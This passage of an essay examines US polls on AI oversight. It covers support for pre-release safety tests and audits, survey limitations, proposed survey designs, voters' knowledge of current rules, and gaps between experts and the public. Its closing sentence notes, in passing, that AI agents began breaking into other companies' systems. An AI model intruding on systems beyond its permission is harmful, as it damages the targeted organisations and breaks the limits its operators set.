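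Support was also steady. A similar survey in March 2024 had found 81% in favour of the test and 77% in favour of audits. The largest change was in support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which fell from 81% to 74%. Opponents had argued that a treaty would give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. People may be more concerned about harm to national security than about slower innovation, although the survey did not test this.

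The sample came from opt-in online panels, and only 7.9% of the people invited took part. Those willing to read briefings on AI policy may already have cared about the subject. The arguments also described drawbacks in general terms. Nobody had to say whether a test was still worthwhile if it delayed a cancer drug by a year, so the survey shows that people will accept some drawbacks, but not how serious those could be.

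Support can fall sharply when a pollster names a price. RealClearPolling describes a poll in which only 12% of respondents would support a data centre that raised monthly energy bills by $50. That price was for building AI, not checking it, but the result shows that people care about costs they can picture. Inspection would cost households far less. If American households paid the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest in embedded evaluation over five years, each would pay about $3 a year. The larger drawback of oversight is delay, which is harder to picture, and people may accept it easily in a poll because they do not know what they would be waiting for.

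A better question would randomly vary both the delay and the danger. Some respondents would consider a one-month delay, others a year or five years, and the model would be either a better office assistant or one that could help someone make a biological weapon. If support matched the risk, it would fall as the delay grew, but more slowly for the dangerous model. If it stayed at 86% in every version, people would be expressing an attitude without weighing the delay or the danger. If it fell equally fast for both models, they would be considering the delay but ignoring the danger.

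People's priorities also indicate what they would give up. In the September AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many did so for protecting workers. About half gave high priority to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, the two goals politicians most often cite as reasons to avoid regulation. But respondents could call every goal important, and the list covered only AI policy, so the poll doesn't show whether voters care more about AI than about health care or food prices.

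AI became a prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections, which Claims Journal attributes to worries about data centres and fear of widespread job losses. Someone who voted for either reason might have helped elect a supporter of independent safety checks, but only by accident, since a candidate can oppose a local data centre and have no view on who should test AI models. Politicians who want to please these voters can block a data centre or promise to protect jobs without creating any new check on developers. They could then meet the public's strongest demands while the most serious dangers went unexamined.

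### What people know about existing checks

People who wrongly assume that someone already inspects AI models may demand too little oversight, as airline passengers did before the 737 MAX crashes. Few surveys have asked Americans what they believe the current rules are, but answers to other questions limit how common this mistake can be. In March 2026, only 13% thought the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and another 13% had no opinion. So at most about a quarter of Americans could have been satisfied because they thought strict rules already existed. CBS News also found that two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

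A mistaken belief could still make people's demands too mild. Someone who thinks a federal agency already tests every powerful model might want only slightly more thorough tests. She would tell a pollster that the government was not doing enough, but she would ask for much more if she knew that no federal agency had the power to require a test. A survey could measure this effect by asking people whether federal law requires independent tests before release, telling half of them the correct answer, and comparing how strict the two groups want the rules to be.

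Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% two years earlier. That confidence may come from using AI products rather than learning about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a July survey of 5,154 adults, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. Annenberg's summer survey loosely fits this. Among people who used AI many times a month, 29% thought the government had regulated it about the right amount, compared with 15% of people who had not used it. Heavy users may also like AI more, or have learned from experience that some fears are exaggerated.

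In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People who follow the news about AI could be reacting to real dangers, or frightened people could be reading more about it. Either way, the figures contradict the common claim that worry about AI comes mainly from ignorance. Studies in Europe contradicted a similar claim about genetically modified food.

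### The public and the experts

The views of AI experts might serve as a standard for how worried the public should be. In a 2025 comparison by the Pew Research Center, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Similarly, 74% of experts thought AI was very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. If the experts are right, the public greatly underestimates the benefits of AI and may therefore accept too much delay.

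However, the experts have their own reasons for optimism. In the same comparison, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, while 24% of the public expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. Both groups may be right, since people who build AI tend to gain from it and a truck driver may lose his job to it. The driver has less to lose from a delay, so he could reasonably want stricter checks than an engineer even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is. People who are experts in building AI are also not necessarily experts on labour markets or on how well a regulator would work.

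Experts and the public were much closer on oversight. More than half of each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Since the groups disagreed so widely about AI's benefits, this agreement is some evidence that the public's demand for oversight does not rest only on pessimism about AI. It does not show how much regulation would be enough, and Pew surveyed both groups well before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.
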